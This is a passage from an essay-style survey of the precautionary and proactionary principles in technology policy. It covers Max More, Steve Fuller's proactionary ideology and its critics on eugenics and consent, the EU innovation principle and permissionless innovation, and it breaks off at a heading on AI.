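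When no measure passes, the government has to use a different version of the precautionary principle. Steel advises starting from a safety target and then requiring as little evidence as possible without creating a contradiction. He also uses consistency to rule measures out. If no version can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, precaution cannot justify it. The same test is a useful check on Bostrom's argument for pre-emptive force against countries that refuse to regulate nanotechnology.

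More has a good argument against Joy under the same test. Suppose a version of the precautionary principle bans anything that has a scientifically plausible way of causing extinction. It would rule out self-copying machines, but it would also rule out a ban on them that leaves the machines to secretive and hostile groups. Joy would have to find a standard of evidence that the machines meet and the ban does not. A careful supporter of precaution can therefore accept More's central objection to relinquishment.

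Steel also rejects a popular argument for playing down the drawbacks of regulation. Some defenders of precaution say that governments have a stronger duty not to harm people than to benefit them, so lost benefits matter less. Steel replies that enacting a regulation is a government action, so any harm it causes is harm the government has done. This supports Kazman's complaint about patients who die while a regulator withholds a good drug.

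But efficiency is a much weaker rule than a comparison of costs and benefits. It favors the cheapest measure that reaches the safety target, whether or not the target is worth the money. If only one measure reaches the target, it could pass even if it is very expensive, unless the expense itself would do enough harm to fail the consistency test. More would say this ignores costs. Steel could answer that when nobody knows the probabilities, the comparison More wants depends on invented numbers.

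### Missed warnings and false alarms

Both sides also appeal to history. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of fourteen case studies of hazards such as asbestos, overfishing and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Each study traces when someone first gave a credible warning, how governments and companies responded, and the resulting costs. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. A second volume in 2013 added about twenty more cases, including leaded petrol and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan.

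These histories are good evidence that waiting for proof can be disastrous, but they are weak evidence of how often early warnings are right, because the cases in the first volume were chosen from hazards that had turned out to be real. A collection of only false alarms could make precaution look foolish.

In a 2007 review for the journal Risk Analysis, Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner looked for "false positives", cases in which governments had regulated a risk that was minor or didn't exist. They searched the literature and interviewed experts on regulation. They found 88 alleged cases and accepted only four: American measures against southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease; the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976; restrictions on the sweetener saccharin; and restrictions on irradiated food, as far as consumers' health was concerned. In many of the rest,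 they judged that the risk was real, the science was still unsettled or nobody had regulated the risk. They concluded that fear of false alarms was not a reasonable argument against precaution.

The review shows that critics had been careless with their examples, but not that only 4 in 88 precautionary measures are mistaken, since the 88 cases were alleged false alarms and not a sample of measures. The classification also favours precaution. A case doesn't count as a false alarm if the science is unsettled, so the burden of proof falls on whoever says the danger was imaginary. Hansen and his colleagues put trade-offs between risks in a separate category, although these are Sunstein's main complaint. A product that companies never developed because of the rules would probably not appear in the literature. Tickner was also a prominent advocate of the precautionary principle.

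False alarms can do damage. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine appears to have caused a paralysing nerve disorder in a few hundred of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from the 2001 cases that the harms of regulating and of not regulating are typically unequal. That is true of the cases in the volume, but to find out whether it is true in general, historians would need to list warnings as they stood at the time, including the forgotten ones, and trace what followed each one.

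### Objections to a presumption for innovation

A presumption in favour of innovation can be as one-sided as Wingspread's presumption against it. The burden of proof also affects how much evidence is gathered. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues that a company has a reason to study its product if it must show that the product is safe. If the product counts as safe until proven otherwise, the company may deliberately avoid finding out. More's rules on forecasting and restitution partly address this problem, but a company that must pay for foreseeable harm may also prefer not to investigate what harm its product could do.

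More's supporters saw difficulties with the forecasting too. In November 2005 Hal Finney told the Extropian list that More's principles would be a much better foundation for progress than anything like precaution. But he noted that part of the advice amounted to imagining scenarios and acting on the most likely one. The list had been debating the usefulness of that method the month before. More's 2013 chapter seems to address this concern by recommending forecasts based on the record of similar projects.

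Relying on later correction also runs into the Collingridge dilemma, described by the British scholar David Collingridge. When a technology is new, people can easily control it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it, which makes it harder to control. More's burden of proof tends to delay restrictions until then, because the evidence he requires usually isn't available earlier.

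*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that the dilemma is real but often less severe than Collingridge thought. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and could clean them up afterwards because the pollutants were familiar even when the engines were new. Civil aviation and nuclear power became safe because engineers and regulators built in backup systems, strict procedures and training. The case of cars supports More's preference for learning by experience, while aviation and nuclear power support precaution. Late control succeeds only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", without sudden collapses or irreversible damage. A self-copying machine loose in the wild would not meet that condition.

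More wanted producers to pay for harm instead of facing bans, but compensation has the same limit. Asbestos diseases often appear decades after exposure, and Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The trust that took over its debts has paid most victims only a small fraction of their claims. Compensation can't bring back those who died, and after human extinction nobody would be left to receive it. More recognised the problem when he ranked lasting harm above temporary harm, but he never made irreversible harm an exception to the burden of proof.

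Critics also object that the people who gain from a technology are often not the ones who bear its risks. The benefits are usually immediate and go to identifiable buyers and sellers, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread over many people. Hansson criticises ordinary risk analysis for adding up costs and benefits without asking who receives them or whether people accepted the risk voluntarily. More's rule that decision makers should consider everyone affected covers the people who bear the risks, but doesn't give them a veto. Giving every affected person a veto would stop nearly everything, including the regulations that protect them. More's proposal of restitution answers the objection better, at least for harms that money can repair.

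### Cascio's reversibility principle

The futurist Jamais Cascio proposed an alternative to both principles on the environmental website WorldChanging. Wikipedia's *Proactionary principle* dates his article to 6 March 2006. *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006), a blog post from the same week, quotes his rule at length. Under this rule, when a beneficial technology might have serious but uncertain drawbacks, people should decide "with a strong bias towards the ability to step back" if harm becomes more likely. They should base their view of the possible harms on science, but allow for unintended uses and interactions with existing systems. They should also count the benefits lost by not going ahead, and reconsider as they learn more.

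Cascio would have engineers design modified organisms that people could remove from the environment if problems emerged. Foresight's "vitamin" for nanomachines follows the same idea, since an escaped machine would stop copying itself when its supply of the vitamin ran out. This approach gives developers a definite task, which neither Wingspread nor More's early drafts did. It also avoids some of the dispute over probabilities, because people can often tell whether they could undo a choice before they know how likely it is to go wrong.

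Cascio himself doubted whether reversal is always possible and whether people can foresee outcomes well enough. He offered the rule as a rough guide and accepted that the most reversible option will sometimes be the wrong one. Further objections in the blog post are that companies may refuse to withdraw a profitable product, that black markets can defeat controls, and that armed forces never give up a weapon once they have it. The last claim is too strong because, as Joy had pointed out, the United States abandoned its biological weapons in 1969.

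The rule favours a temporary halt over both a permanent ban and an irreversible release, since people can lift a halt later. More would reply that the deaths of patients during the halt are also irreversible. But the survivors of a halt could still change course, which would be impossible after extinction.

### Verdoux on progress

More's presumption depends partly on history. If technology has usually made life better, it makes sense to expect the next invention to do so too. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, attacks that expectation with three arguments. Verdoux was a pseudonym of Phil Torres, who was a transhumanist at the time and later, as Émile Torres, became one of the movement's best-known critics.

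Verdoux counts only one or two of the 23 categories of existential risk in Bostrom's 2002 list as existing before 1945, and infers that the danger has grown and might even grow exponentially along with the technologies that cause it. Verdoux supports this with three estimates: John Leslie's 30 percent chance of extinction within 500 years; Bostrom's minimum of 25 percent, which Verdoux applies to the next 100 years; and Martin Rees's 50 percent chance that intelligent life will not survive this century.

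The number of categories is weak evidence, because four of the 23 are headed "something unforeseen" and a longer list need not mean a higher total risk. The estimates together don't establish a trend either. Leslie's figure comes to about 7 percent per century if the risk is spread evenly, so the three authors' estimates for roughly the same period differ by a factor of seven. Still, Verdoux's argument needs only the claim that people can now destroy themselves in ways they couldn't in 1900, which is plainly true.

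The historical argument is more original. Verdoux thinks believers in progress count the problems that technology solves and forget those it created. If Kurzweil's "blue goo" ever defeats grey goo, people will celebrate, although they will only be about as safe as they were before anyone could make either. This is a fair criticism of some forecasts, but it applies less well to smallpox or natural famine, which people suffered long before modern industry.

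Verdoux's third argument draws on the work of the anthropologist Mark Cohen. Kurzweil contrasts modern life with the short, poor and sickly lives of a few centuries ago. Verdoux answers that European city dwellers of that period may have been among the unhealthiest people in history, and that earlier hunter-gatherers were healthier and had more leisure. Health declined with the adoption of farming and recovered widely only in the twentieth century. Even so, the recovery is the part of the record most relevant to modern medicine, and life expectancy has since risen greatly in both rich and poor countries.

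Verdoux nonetheless favours neither precaution nor relinquishment. The paper accepts that transhumanism will raise the risk of self-destruction, but argues that the alternatives would raise it more. Bans would drive research underground, and people with enhanced minds might manage the dangers better. In *Rational Capitulationism*, a short summary, Torres (2009) admits concentrating on new risks and giving less attention to the defences that might match them. The paper mentions More's principle only in passing, so it criticises the optimism behind the principle rather than its rules.

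### Who must prove what

Moderate supporters of the precautionary and proactionary principles all want good science, proportionate measures, a comparison of alternatives and later review. Holbrook and Briggle argue that the two principles are "not all that different" when people use them to make policy. The two sides disagree about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

In a simple model, let *p* be the probability that a technology is harmful, *H* the loss if people allow it and it is harmful, and *R* the loss if they restrict it and it is harmless. Allowing it has an expected loss of *pH*, and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*R*, so restricting it is better when *p* is greater than *R* / (*R* + *H*).

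| Loss from wrongly allowing, compared with wrongly restricting | Restrict if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|
| One ninth as large | 90 percent |
| Equal | 50 percent |
| 9 times as large | 10 percent |
| 99 times as large | 1 percent |
| 999,999 times as large | 1 in a million |

A single burden of proof for every technology will be wrong for many of them, whichever side bears it. Opponents of a crop that could save many children's lives and might do slight ecological harm should have to produce strong evidence. But if a machine could destroy the biosphere and has a safe substitute, opponents should only have to show a small probability that it would do so.

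Arcuri suggests sharing the burden of proof. Opponents would first have to produce some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the innovator would then have to supply information about safety. Max More asks opponents for far more evidence at the first step. The laboratory experiment on caterpillars probably would not satisfy him, but under Arcuri's proposal it might be enough to make the maize company pay for field studies.

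The model is least helpful for the dangers that worried Joy, because nobody knows the probability *p* and the harm *H* is enormous. If *H* is large enough, almost any probability justifies a restriction, so people can argue against anything by inventing a catastrophe it might cause, and they can argue against the restriction in the same way. Gardiner tries to prevent this by admitting only realistic threats, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a runaway replicator or a hostile superintelligence is realistic.

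*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two ways to justify extra caution about an acknowledged threat. People who can't assign a precise probability may decide as if the odds were against them, or they may give worse outcomes more weight. Someone who accepts neither can still multiply a rough probability by the size of the loss, although More's rule about proven threats conflicts with this approach.

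## Steve Fuller and the academic recasting after 2010

More and his critics argued about how much evidence should justify restricting a technology. Steve Fuller, a professor at the University of Warwick, thought they were really arguing about what human beings are for. From 2012 he turned More's principle into a political ideology in which the state would encourage people to take risks and compensate those who were harmed.

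### Why Fuller took up the principle

Fuller's field is social epistemology, the study of how people do and should organise the pursuit of knowledge. While traditional epistemologists mostly ask what justifies one person's belief, social epistemologists ask who should choose what scientists study, which experts the public should trust, and who should bear the consequences of mistakes. Fuller founded the field's first journal in 1987 and published his book *Social Epistemology* the next year.

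Lynch's critical account of Fuller's career, *Social Epistemology Transformed* (2016), divides it into three stages. Fuller first argued that somebody has to decide how to organise research, because every arrangement has drawbacks. He then wanted the public to have more say in those decisions. The third stage came after he testified in Kitzmiller v. Dover, a 2005 American court case, in favour of teaching intelligent design, the view that a mind designed living things. He came to believe that people share in God's creative power and should experiment as boldly as they can, including on themselves.

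Fuller also had an older belief that errors are useful. In 2012 he wrote that an intellectual would rather say something false that others later correct than something true that stops them from inquiring further. He thought his interest in proactionary attitudes had arguably grown out of this belief. According to Lynch, Fuller was generalising from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting bold theories. But Popper also observed that scientists can let their theories die in their place, whereas the patient may die when an experimental treatment fails.

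### A new political axis

In *Humanity 2.0* (2011), the first book of a trilogy, Fuller saw people's understanding of themselves moving in two opposite directions, towards humanity's animal origins and away from biology altogether. He turned this into a political forecast in *The Future of Ideological Conflict* (2012), an article published on the website Project Syndicate on 7 May, the day after the French presidential election. Fuller recalled that "left" and "right" come from the seating in the French National Assembly after 1789, and predicted that attitudes to risk would replace them.

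Fuller argued that the right was already divided between traditionalists and libertarians, and the left between communitarians, who put shared local life first, and technocrats, who trust expert planning. He expected the traditionalists and communitarians to form a precautionary side that tries to prevent the worst outcomes, and the libertarians and technocrats to form a proactionary side that promotes the best opportunities. A proactionary state would act "like a venture capitalist writ large". Neither side would restore the postwar welfare state's promise that people could have as many children as they liked and count on a secure life for them.

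Fuller called the two sides "down" and "up", an idea he took from the Iranian futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030. In *Upwingers: A Futurist Manifesto* (1973), Esfandiary declared that up-wingers accept "no human predicament as permanent". He considered the whole left and right "down", because both wanted only to improve life within its existing limits. Fuller changed the scheme by drawing his up-wing from half of the left and half of the right. In *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, an October 2014 interview with the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that favours technology, he also called down-wingers green and up-wingers black, after the dark sky of outer space.

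Some of his opponents accepted part of this picture. The philosopher Rupert Read, who defends precaution, wrote of a "struggle now shaping up" and named Fuller as an able representative of the "Promethean" side. But Read considered the precautionary principle essential only in a limited set of contexts, such as genetically modified organisms, so he was not defending it as a whole ideology.

David and Meredith, in *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, doubt that the division is new. They point out that the British left long included both romantics like William Morris and the Fabians, socialists who favoured gradual reform by experts. They see similar differences on the right between nineteenth-century Whigs and Tories. If these groups could share a side for more than a century, disagreement about technology may not break up the old alliances now.

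### The Proactionary Imperative

Fuller wrote the last book of his trilogy, *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), with Veronika Lipińska, who worked in Warwick's law department. The book offers a foundation for transhumanism in four chapters on politics, theology, biology and law, and a fifth that presents a manifesto.

The chapter on politics sets out the new axis. The book opens by comparing the psychology of modern progress to a pyramid scheme, in which each person's success depends on recruiting others. Fuller explained the comparison in *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, the second part of the Breakthrough Institute's interview. He admitted that the same psychology had caused the recent financial crash, but thought that over a longer period it had also produced real progress. He added that people's mistakes about risk may cancel out. For example, promoters of huge engineering projects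 underestimate the costs but also overestimate the benefits, so the projects get built.

Underestimating a project's costs and overestimating its benefits do not cancel out. Suppose a tunnel will cost £10 billion and bring benefits worth £8 billion, but its promoters forecast a cost of £6 billion and benefits of £12 billion. Both errors make the tunnel look better than it is, and the public loses £2 billion if it is built. More's forecasting rules were meant to correct this kind of optimism, whereas Fuller saw it as useful.

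#### Humans as apprentice gods

The theology starts from the claim in Genesis that God made humans in his image. Fuller and Lipińska trace their reading of this claim to the medieval theologian Duns Scotus. Earlier theologians had stressed how different God is from anything in the world. Scotus held that words such as "good" have the same basic meaning when applied to God and to people, which makes it easier to see the difference between God and people as one of degree. Fuller and Lipińska conclude that people can become more like God by understanding and remaking nature, starting with themselves. They call this "theomimesis", the imitation of God.

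In a sympathetic review, *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska*, Scalambrino (2014) reports that Fuller said in a 2012 lecture that people might be able to discover how nature works locally without understanding how their discoveries affect the whole. For example, a biologist who knows exactly what a gene does in maize may still not know what the maize will do to a landscape. This is very close to the usual argument for precaution, and believing in theomimesis does not answer it.

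The theology also doesn't show that anyone has to take risks. David and Meredith list other Christian ideas of God's relation to the world, including one in which people are stewards of nature, and conclude that "none is 'imperative'". Frodeman (2020), in *Blank and Pitiless*, objects that the god Fuller wants people to resemble is "all-knowing and all-manipulating rather than all-caring". Someone trying to imitate a caring god might well begin by protecting people from dangerous experiments.

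#### Eugenics as a path not taken

In the chapter *Proactionary Biology*, Fuller and Lipińska (2014) try to recover eugenics, which means improving the human population by influencing who has children or which traits the children inherit. They say they study history to find points where people could have chosen differently, so that they can reconsider the rejected choices today. They look to the British Fabians and American Progressives of the early twentieth century, who helped create the welfare state and often supported eugenics. Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that these reformers wanted to enhance people, but that the welfare state gradually came to offer the poor only security.

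Scalambrino quotes the book's admission, "Yes, this is eugenics", and the authors' explanation that they mean neither the old authoritarian version nor a free market in designer babies. They want something in between, with public support and collective ownership.

#### Rights, duties and property in genes

The legal chapter begins with the European Union, where Fuller and Lipińska think precaution became important because it already had a place in international environmental law and suited a welfare state that protects people instead of promoting them. As a result, they argue, officials always ask who might be harmed before who might benefit. They think this is humane only if disruption to one's usual way of life is the worst thing that can happen.

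They propose a right, or even a duty, to take part in science. A welfare state run on their principles would "teach people about the risks they already take" and let them take new ones. The proactionary principle would be the general rule for innovation, and precaution a limited exception. Anyone who invoked precaution would bear the burden of proof, as in More's versions. Fuller thought laboratory tests and clinical trials could only map the possible effects, and that technologies combining several sciences could be tested adequately only in the real world. Some of these tests will injure people, so compensation is very important. He wanted to work out what would count as adequate compensation for "the inevitable errors", but the interview gives no rates and no rule for injuries that money cannot repair.

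Their most original proposal is "hedgenetics", a collective right to own genes combined with a duty to look after them. Suppose 500 people share a rare gene variant that protects them from heart disease. A company might study their blood, develop a drug and owe them nothing. Under hedgenetics, they would jointly own the rights to the variant, license them to the company and share the income. The name comes from hedge funds, because pooling the rights is supposed to protect the owners if the value of their genetic information changes.

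In 2013 the US Supreme Court had ruled that nobody can patent a naturally occurring stretch of human DNA, so the plan would have required new law in America. David and Meredith also find it paradoxical to make genes intellectual property if the purpose is to keep them out of corporate hands. Scalambrino worries that legislators might first agree that genes can be property and then fail to give them to the people who carry them, leaving those people worse off than before.

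#### The manifesto

The book ends with a "Proactionary Manifesto". Fuller had already suggested that people on both sides should organise like political parties, so that voters could see what was at stake. But in the 2014 interview he acknowledged that writing an up-wing manifesto was much easier than winning elections with it. He said that rich libertarians in Silicon Valley were trying to get beyond the reach of governments, while progressive technocrats depended on trade unions and groups that claimed to speak for the poor.

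### What changed from More

| | More | Fuller and Lipińska |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A procedure for deciding about a technology | An ideology for one side of a new political divide |
| Who leads | Individuals and companies | A state that organises experiments and shares their costs |
| Taking part | Voluntary | A right, and possibly a duty |
| Compensation | From the producer, or the user if at fault | Through a reformed welfare state |
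| What a risky life is for | The person's own improvement | Also an investment in what humanity can become |

Fuller admired governments that experimented on a large scale, whereas More had distrusted central planning. One of Fuller's examples was the American policy of busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to mix races and classes. He had "no principled objection to the coercive exercise of power", as long as those in power named a positive goal by which others could judge them.

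A state can compensate victims even when the producer is bankrupt, because it can tax everyone who benefits. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, add that Fuller wanted the state in charge so that corporations would not run risky research for profit alone. However, a state that sponsors an experiment and also decides how much to pay its victims has a reason to underestimate the damage.

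The last row of the table matters most for consent. Suppose an experiment kills 50 of its 1,000 participants and leads to a treatment that saves 5,000 other people. Under More's 1998 principles, the first question is whether the 1,000 agreed to the risk. If their lives are investments in humanity, the return is 100 lives saved for each one lost, whether or not they agreed. Fuller and Lipińska can still require consent, but the idea of investment gives them no reason to do so.

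### Holbrook and Briggle on knowing and acting

In March 2013, before the book came out, Fuller and Lipińska debated the proactionary principle by email with the philosophers Britt Holbrook and Adam Briggle. Holbrook and Briggle had written one of the first academic studies of the principle from outside transhumanism. They saw the precautionary and proactionary principles as answers to the same question of how much people need to know before they act.

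Their example is fracking, the injection of fluid at high pressure to release oil and gas from rock. In 1947 engineers tried it on a well in Kansas with 1,000 gallons of thickened petrol, with unimpressive results. In 1949 they treated 332 wells, and production rose by an average of 75 percent. The engineers knew enough to justify another attempt if the only question was whether the wells would produce more, but they knew much less about the effects on groundwater. How much knowledge is enough therefore depends partly on whether a person owns the well or drinks the groundwater.

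Holbrook and Briggle argue that neither principle can settle such a case. Supporters of precaution want to prevent the worst outcome, which is pollution for an environmentalist and a poor return for an investor. Both could call themselves precautionary and demand opposite policies. People also change sides depending on the case. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is cautious about fracking and bold about solar power, and a libertarian may want precaution when the drilling is next to his house. People can then use a principle to disguise a decision they have already made for other reasons. At best, it gives them a way to discuss their values openly.

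Holbrook and Briggle place the precautionary and proactionary principles on a single scale that runs from acting with no knowledge of the risks to waiting for complete knowledge. Nobody seriously defends either end. They would replace arguments about the burden of proof with a case-by-case discussion of the "burden of risk", meaning who has to reduce the uncertainty, who would suffer which harms, and who would repair them. Before drilling a fracking well, for example, a company might pay for groundwater studies and set aside money for a new water supply.

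*Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"* (Briggle, Fuller and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the emails in the online journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective. Lipińska objected that if precaution can be proactionary in practice, it is no longer a principle but a mere tool of inquiry. Holbrook replied that this was the point, since principles should only guide decisions.

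Fuller answered that the two sides disagree about the value of being human. He asked whether people are animals with oversized brains or "deities in need of more resources". Briggle accepted that someone could be a proactionary in this sense, but denied that this outlook leads to a single formula for policy. Holbrook suspected that Fuller and Lipińska wanted to bring a particular philosophy, with a predetermined view of humanity's future, into policy disguised as a principle.

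Fuller's best reply was about fracking, which a judge has to presume is either bad until the drillers show that the damage will be small, or good until opponents show that damage is probable. Discussing the burden of risk does not remove this choice, because the company and its neighbours may still disagree when the studies are finished, and meanwhile the well is either operating or not. But the reply does not show that the same presumption should apply to fracking, vaccines and self-copying machines, or that a belief about humanity's place in nature should decide which presumption to use.

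Holbrook and Briggle also took up Nietzsche's remark that "knowledge kills action" to make a more ambitious claim, that people who follow a principle fixed in advance are not really acting, since the principle has already determined what they do. This goes too far. A doctor who has thought about consent and resolves never to operate without it is still acting freely when she follows that rule. Fixed rules also protect people from officials who would otherwise decide each case to suit their friends. *Knowledge kills action*, a later version for a peer-reviewed journal, kept the argument that principles should play a limited role in policy.

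### Eugenics, experiments and consent

Most of the anger at the book was about what it might mean for people who had not volunteered. The bioethicist Carl Elliott reviewed it for New Scientist, and the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted an excerpt. Elliott quotes Fuller and Lipińska as writing that their programme would need "mass surveillance and experimentation" and that many people might turn out to have been "used or sacrificed for science". He saw little sign that they knew how this would sound to disabled people or ethnic minorities, whose past abuse led to the present rules on research.

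He mentions two of those rules' origins, the Tuskegee study and the Nuremberg Code. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service studied about 400 black men with syphilis near Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them what they had, and left them untreated even after penicillin became available. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which American judges wrote after trying Nazi doctors, makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and lets subjects leave an experiment. A duty to take part in science is hard to reconcile with that code.

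The Utopia or Dystopia blog review *God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat* calls this the most "morally anchored" work by Fuller that the reviewer has read, but questions the premise that looser rules would speed up medicine. If they did, the reviewer argues, the Soviet Union and China should have been among the most medically advanced countries. The comparison is rough, since both countries had many other problems, but Fuller and Lipińska needed evidence for the premise and the reviewer found none. The review also notes that thousands of genes affect a trait like intelligence, so altering a few might achieve little and cause other disorders. It finds hardly any discussion of how to protect children, although eugenics has always been mainly about reproduction.

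Lynch objects to the moral theory behind the book. Fuller defends theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits suffering, and treats errors and even evils as lessons on the way to a just world. Lynch calls this "cosmic utilitarianism" and thinks it could excuse any amount of suffering. He expects that a few people would get the enhancements while many would suffer from the failed experiments.

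Fuller (2016) largely kept his position in *Social Epistemology for Theodicy without Deference*. He replied that compassion is not a virtue in itself and can do harm if it makes people feel safe when they are not. He compared eugenics to voting, arguing that responsible citizens already ask which policies would be good for everyone, and could also ask what sort of people they want in their society before deciding for themselves whether to have children. He conceded that even the eugenicists of the welfare states had held crude ideas of ability and disability, which led to "unfortunate policies". He still thought that morality was moving towards eugenics, "and it is to a better place".

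"Unfortunate" is a mild word for those policies. American states sterilised about 60,000 people under eugenic laws, and Sweden sterilised about 63,000 between the 1930s and the 1970s, many of them under pressure. These were democracies, and reformers of the kind Fuller admires supported the laws, so the history counts against his middle way as well as against dictatorship. The comparison with voting doesn't help much, since he admits that a majority can dominate a minority. Scalambrino had the same worry about letting popular opinion control people's genetic information.

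Fuller thought transhumanists should respond to public distrust by being more candid. He told the Breakthrough Institute that they should stop presenting speculative treatments as small steps beyond ordinary medicine, admit the dangers and appeal to courage. In the same interview he discussed an experiment in which Facebook had altered the news feeds of about 700,000 users to see how their emotions changed. He considered the resulting scandal mainly a problem of rhetoric, and guessed that most users would have welcomed the research if the company had told them they could use the results. But Facebook had not asked them, and Fuller's guess that they would have agreed cannot substitute for their consent.

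Fuller was more worried about people who refuse enhancement. He thought the greatest threat of new inequality was how others would respond to those who wish to remain as they are and keep their present human rights. Yet in 2015 he compared opponents of transhumanism to zombies. Synthetic Zero's *Politics as Zombie Warfare* (2015) objects that this betrays the humanism transhumanists claim to continue, because a humanist has to treat opponents as rational beings. The comparison would also make it easier to disregard the people Fuller said he wanted to protect.

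### Up-wing politics in the 2020s

The up-wing has since gained powerful supporters, though not in the way Fuller predicted. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a recent article from the University of East London, Thomas traces the idea from FM-2030 to the technology billionaires who allied themselves with Donald Trump. Thomas, who sides with the down-wing, finds three themes in their politics: hierarchy, the ranking of people by intelligence; exit, the wish to escape taxes, governments or the Earth; and scale, the use of an enormous imagined future to make present suffering look unimportant.

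Fuller had expected libertarians to leave the traditionalists and join the technocrats of the left. According to Thomas, many of the richest libertarians instead joined a movement that won votes through nationalism and hostility to immigration. They also wanted a smaller state, whereas Fuller had hoped the state would organise and insure risk-taking.

Thomas is too quick to treat Fuller as one of them. He cites Fuller's later proposal for a "Republic of Humanity", which would admit humans, animals or machines that show a capacity for "self-assertion against a countervailing force". Thomas takes this to mean that anyone who is not at the top has "no right to an existence at all". But the passage he quotes is about who deserves rights, and does not say that everyone else may be killed. The test is still alarming, because a newborn baby or a person with severe dementia could fail it.

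Thomas concludes that down-wingers should reject Fuller's axis because the future is not a choice between technological progress and relinquishment. His own examples give another reason, which is that the axis combines the question of how far people should change themselves with the question of how much risk they should take to do so. He counts both Bostrom's followers and the effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, as up-wing. Both groups hope for a future beyond present human limits, but many of Bostrom's followers fear that AI will cause extinction and want much more caution. Transhumanists were already disagreeing about how much risk to take in 2001.

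## Proactionary reasoning in technology policy and AI disputes, 2013 to 2026

While Fuller was turning the proactionary principle into an ideology, business groups and policy writers were promoting rules with a similar purpose. Since 2023, opponents of limits on AI have made many of the same arguments as More. Most of these people do not mention him, and they could have found the same ideas in Wildavsky, Kazman or Bailey. More's influence is documented only for those who cite him or the Extropians, or who belonged to the movement.

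### The innovation principle in Brussels

In October 2013 the chief executives of twelve multinational companies wrote to the presidents of the European Commission, the European Council and the European Parliament. They complained of "a simple reliance on the precautionary principle", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Looking for real transparency* (2013), an open letter from a group that monitors corporate lobbying. They proposed an "innovation principle", under which officials considering precautionary legislation should also assess and address its effect on innovation. The World Economic Forum's *Does Europe dare to innovate?* (2014) makes the companies' case. Its main example is the Commission's reluctance to decide on plant biotechnology products, which left companies in legal uncertainty.

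The innovation principle came from the European Risk Forum, which ECNH (2019), the Swiss federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology, calls a think tank closely allied with the chemical, tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Innovation principle trap* (2018) traces the principle's rise through released documents. In June 2015 the forum and two large business associations published a joint position paper, and the EU's research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, endorsed the principle the same day. A Commission staff paper took it up a few months later, citing only the business groups' paper. In May 2016 ministers included it in their official conclusions, under a Dutch presidency that had worked closely with the lobbyists. Some governments wanted the conclusions to make clear that the precautionary principle kept its authority, but the Council only "recalls"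 that principle in a footnote.

These accounts trace the innovation principle to the companies and their think tank rather than to More, whose proactionary principle it only resembles. It is also much weaker than his, because it requires officials to assess how much innovation a restriction would prevent, as More also wanted, but leaves the burden of proof where it was. The Commission had already asked in 2000 for a comparison of the costs of acting and not acting, so on paper the companies gained rather little.

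Corporate Europe Observatory still saw a threat. Nobody had defined "innovation", so a company could easily claim that a rule would harm it, and the forum had told Commission officials that the EU's chemicals law should trigger the principle. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex argued that innovation can go in many directions, not just forward or back, and that precaution helps a society choose among them instead of leaving the choice to the most powerful companies. The forum's connection with tobacco companies is a good reason to want independent estimates of lost benefits, but it does not make counting them wrong.

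Neither the hopes nor the fears about the innovation principle seem to have come true. In *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, a study for the Commission, Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026) examined 219 impact assessments from 2020 to 2025 and found direct references to the principle in only two. Another, for the EU's AI Act, cited the Commission's optional guidance on applying it. Forty of the assessments, or 18 percent, explicitly examined effects on research and innovation, compared with 35 percent in 2017 and 2018. The innovation principle still lacks a clear legal basis, whereas the precautionary principle is in the EU's founding treaties.

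The European Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation* now presents the innovation principle as compatible with "rigorous standards" and recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. In September 2026, the Commission proposed a European Innovation Act, along with a common framework for sandboxes. The press release, which Europalov's *Forordning om europeisk innovasjon* (2026) reproduces, does not mention the innovation principle. Sandboxes suit Wildavsky's view that people learn by trying things, and supporters of precaution can accept them as long as harm from a failed test cannot spread.

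### Permissionless innovation

In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute in Virginia, proposed a rule much closer to More's. He argued that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models without asking permission, unless opponents make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Society should deal with any other problems as they arise.

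Thierer's main example is the internet. In the 1990s the American government let companies develop online services without licences, and Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. American companies came to dominate the industry. But the example favours his argument, because an early website could fail without injuring anyone. It does not show that the same policy would work for a technology that nobody can withdraw.

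Thierer explicitly draws on Wildavsky for the distinction between anticipation and resilience and the case for trial and error. It is harder to establish that he drew on More. Thierer and More both put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, and both prefer lawsuits and compensation to approval in advance, but Thierer could have taken all of these ideas from Wildavsky and the common law.

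He also makes an exception that More never made, accepting that some precaution may be necessary when a threatened harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. This exception would cover a self-copying machine about to escape. It might not cover a hostile superintelligence, because the harm is neither tangible nor immediate until someone has built one, and by then it may be too late to prevent it.

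### More on AI since 2023

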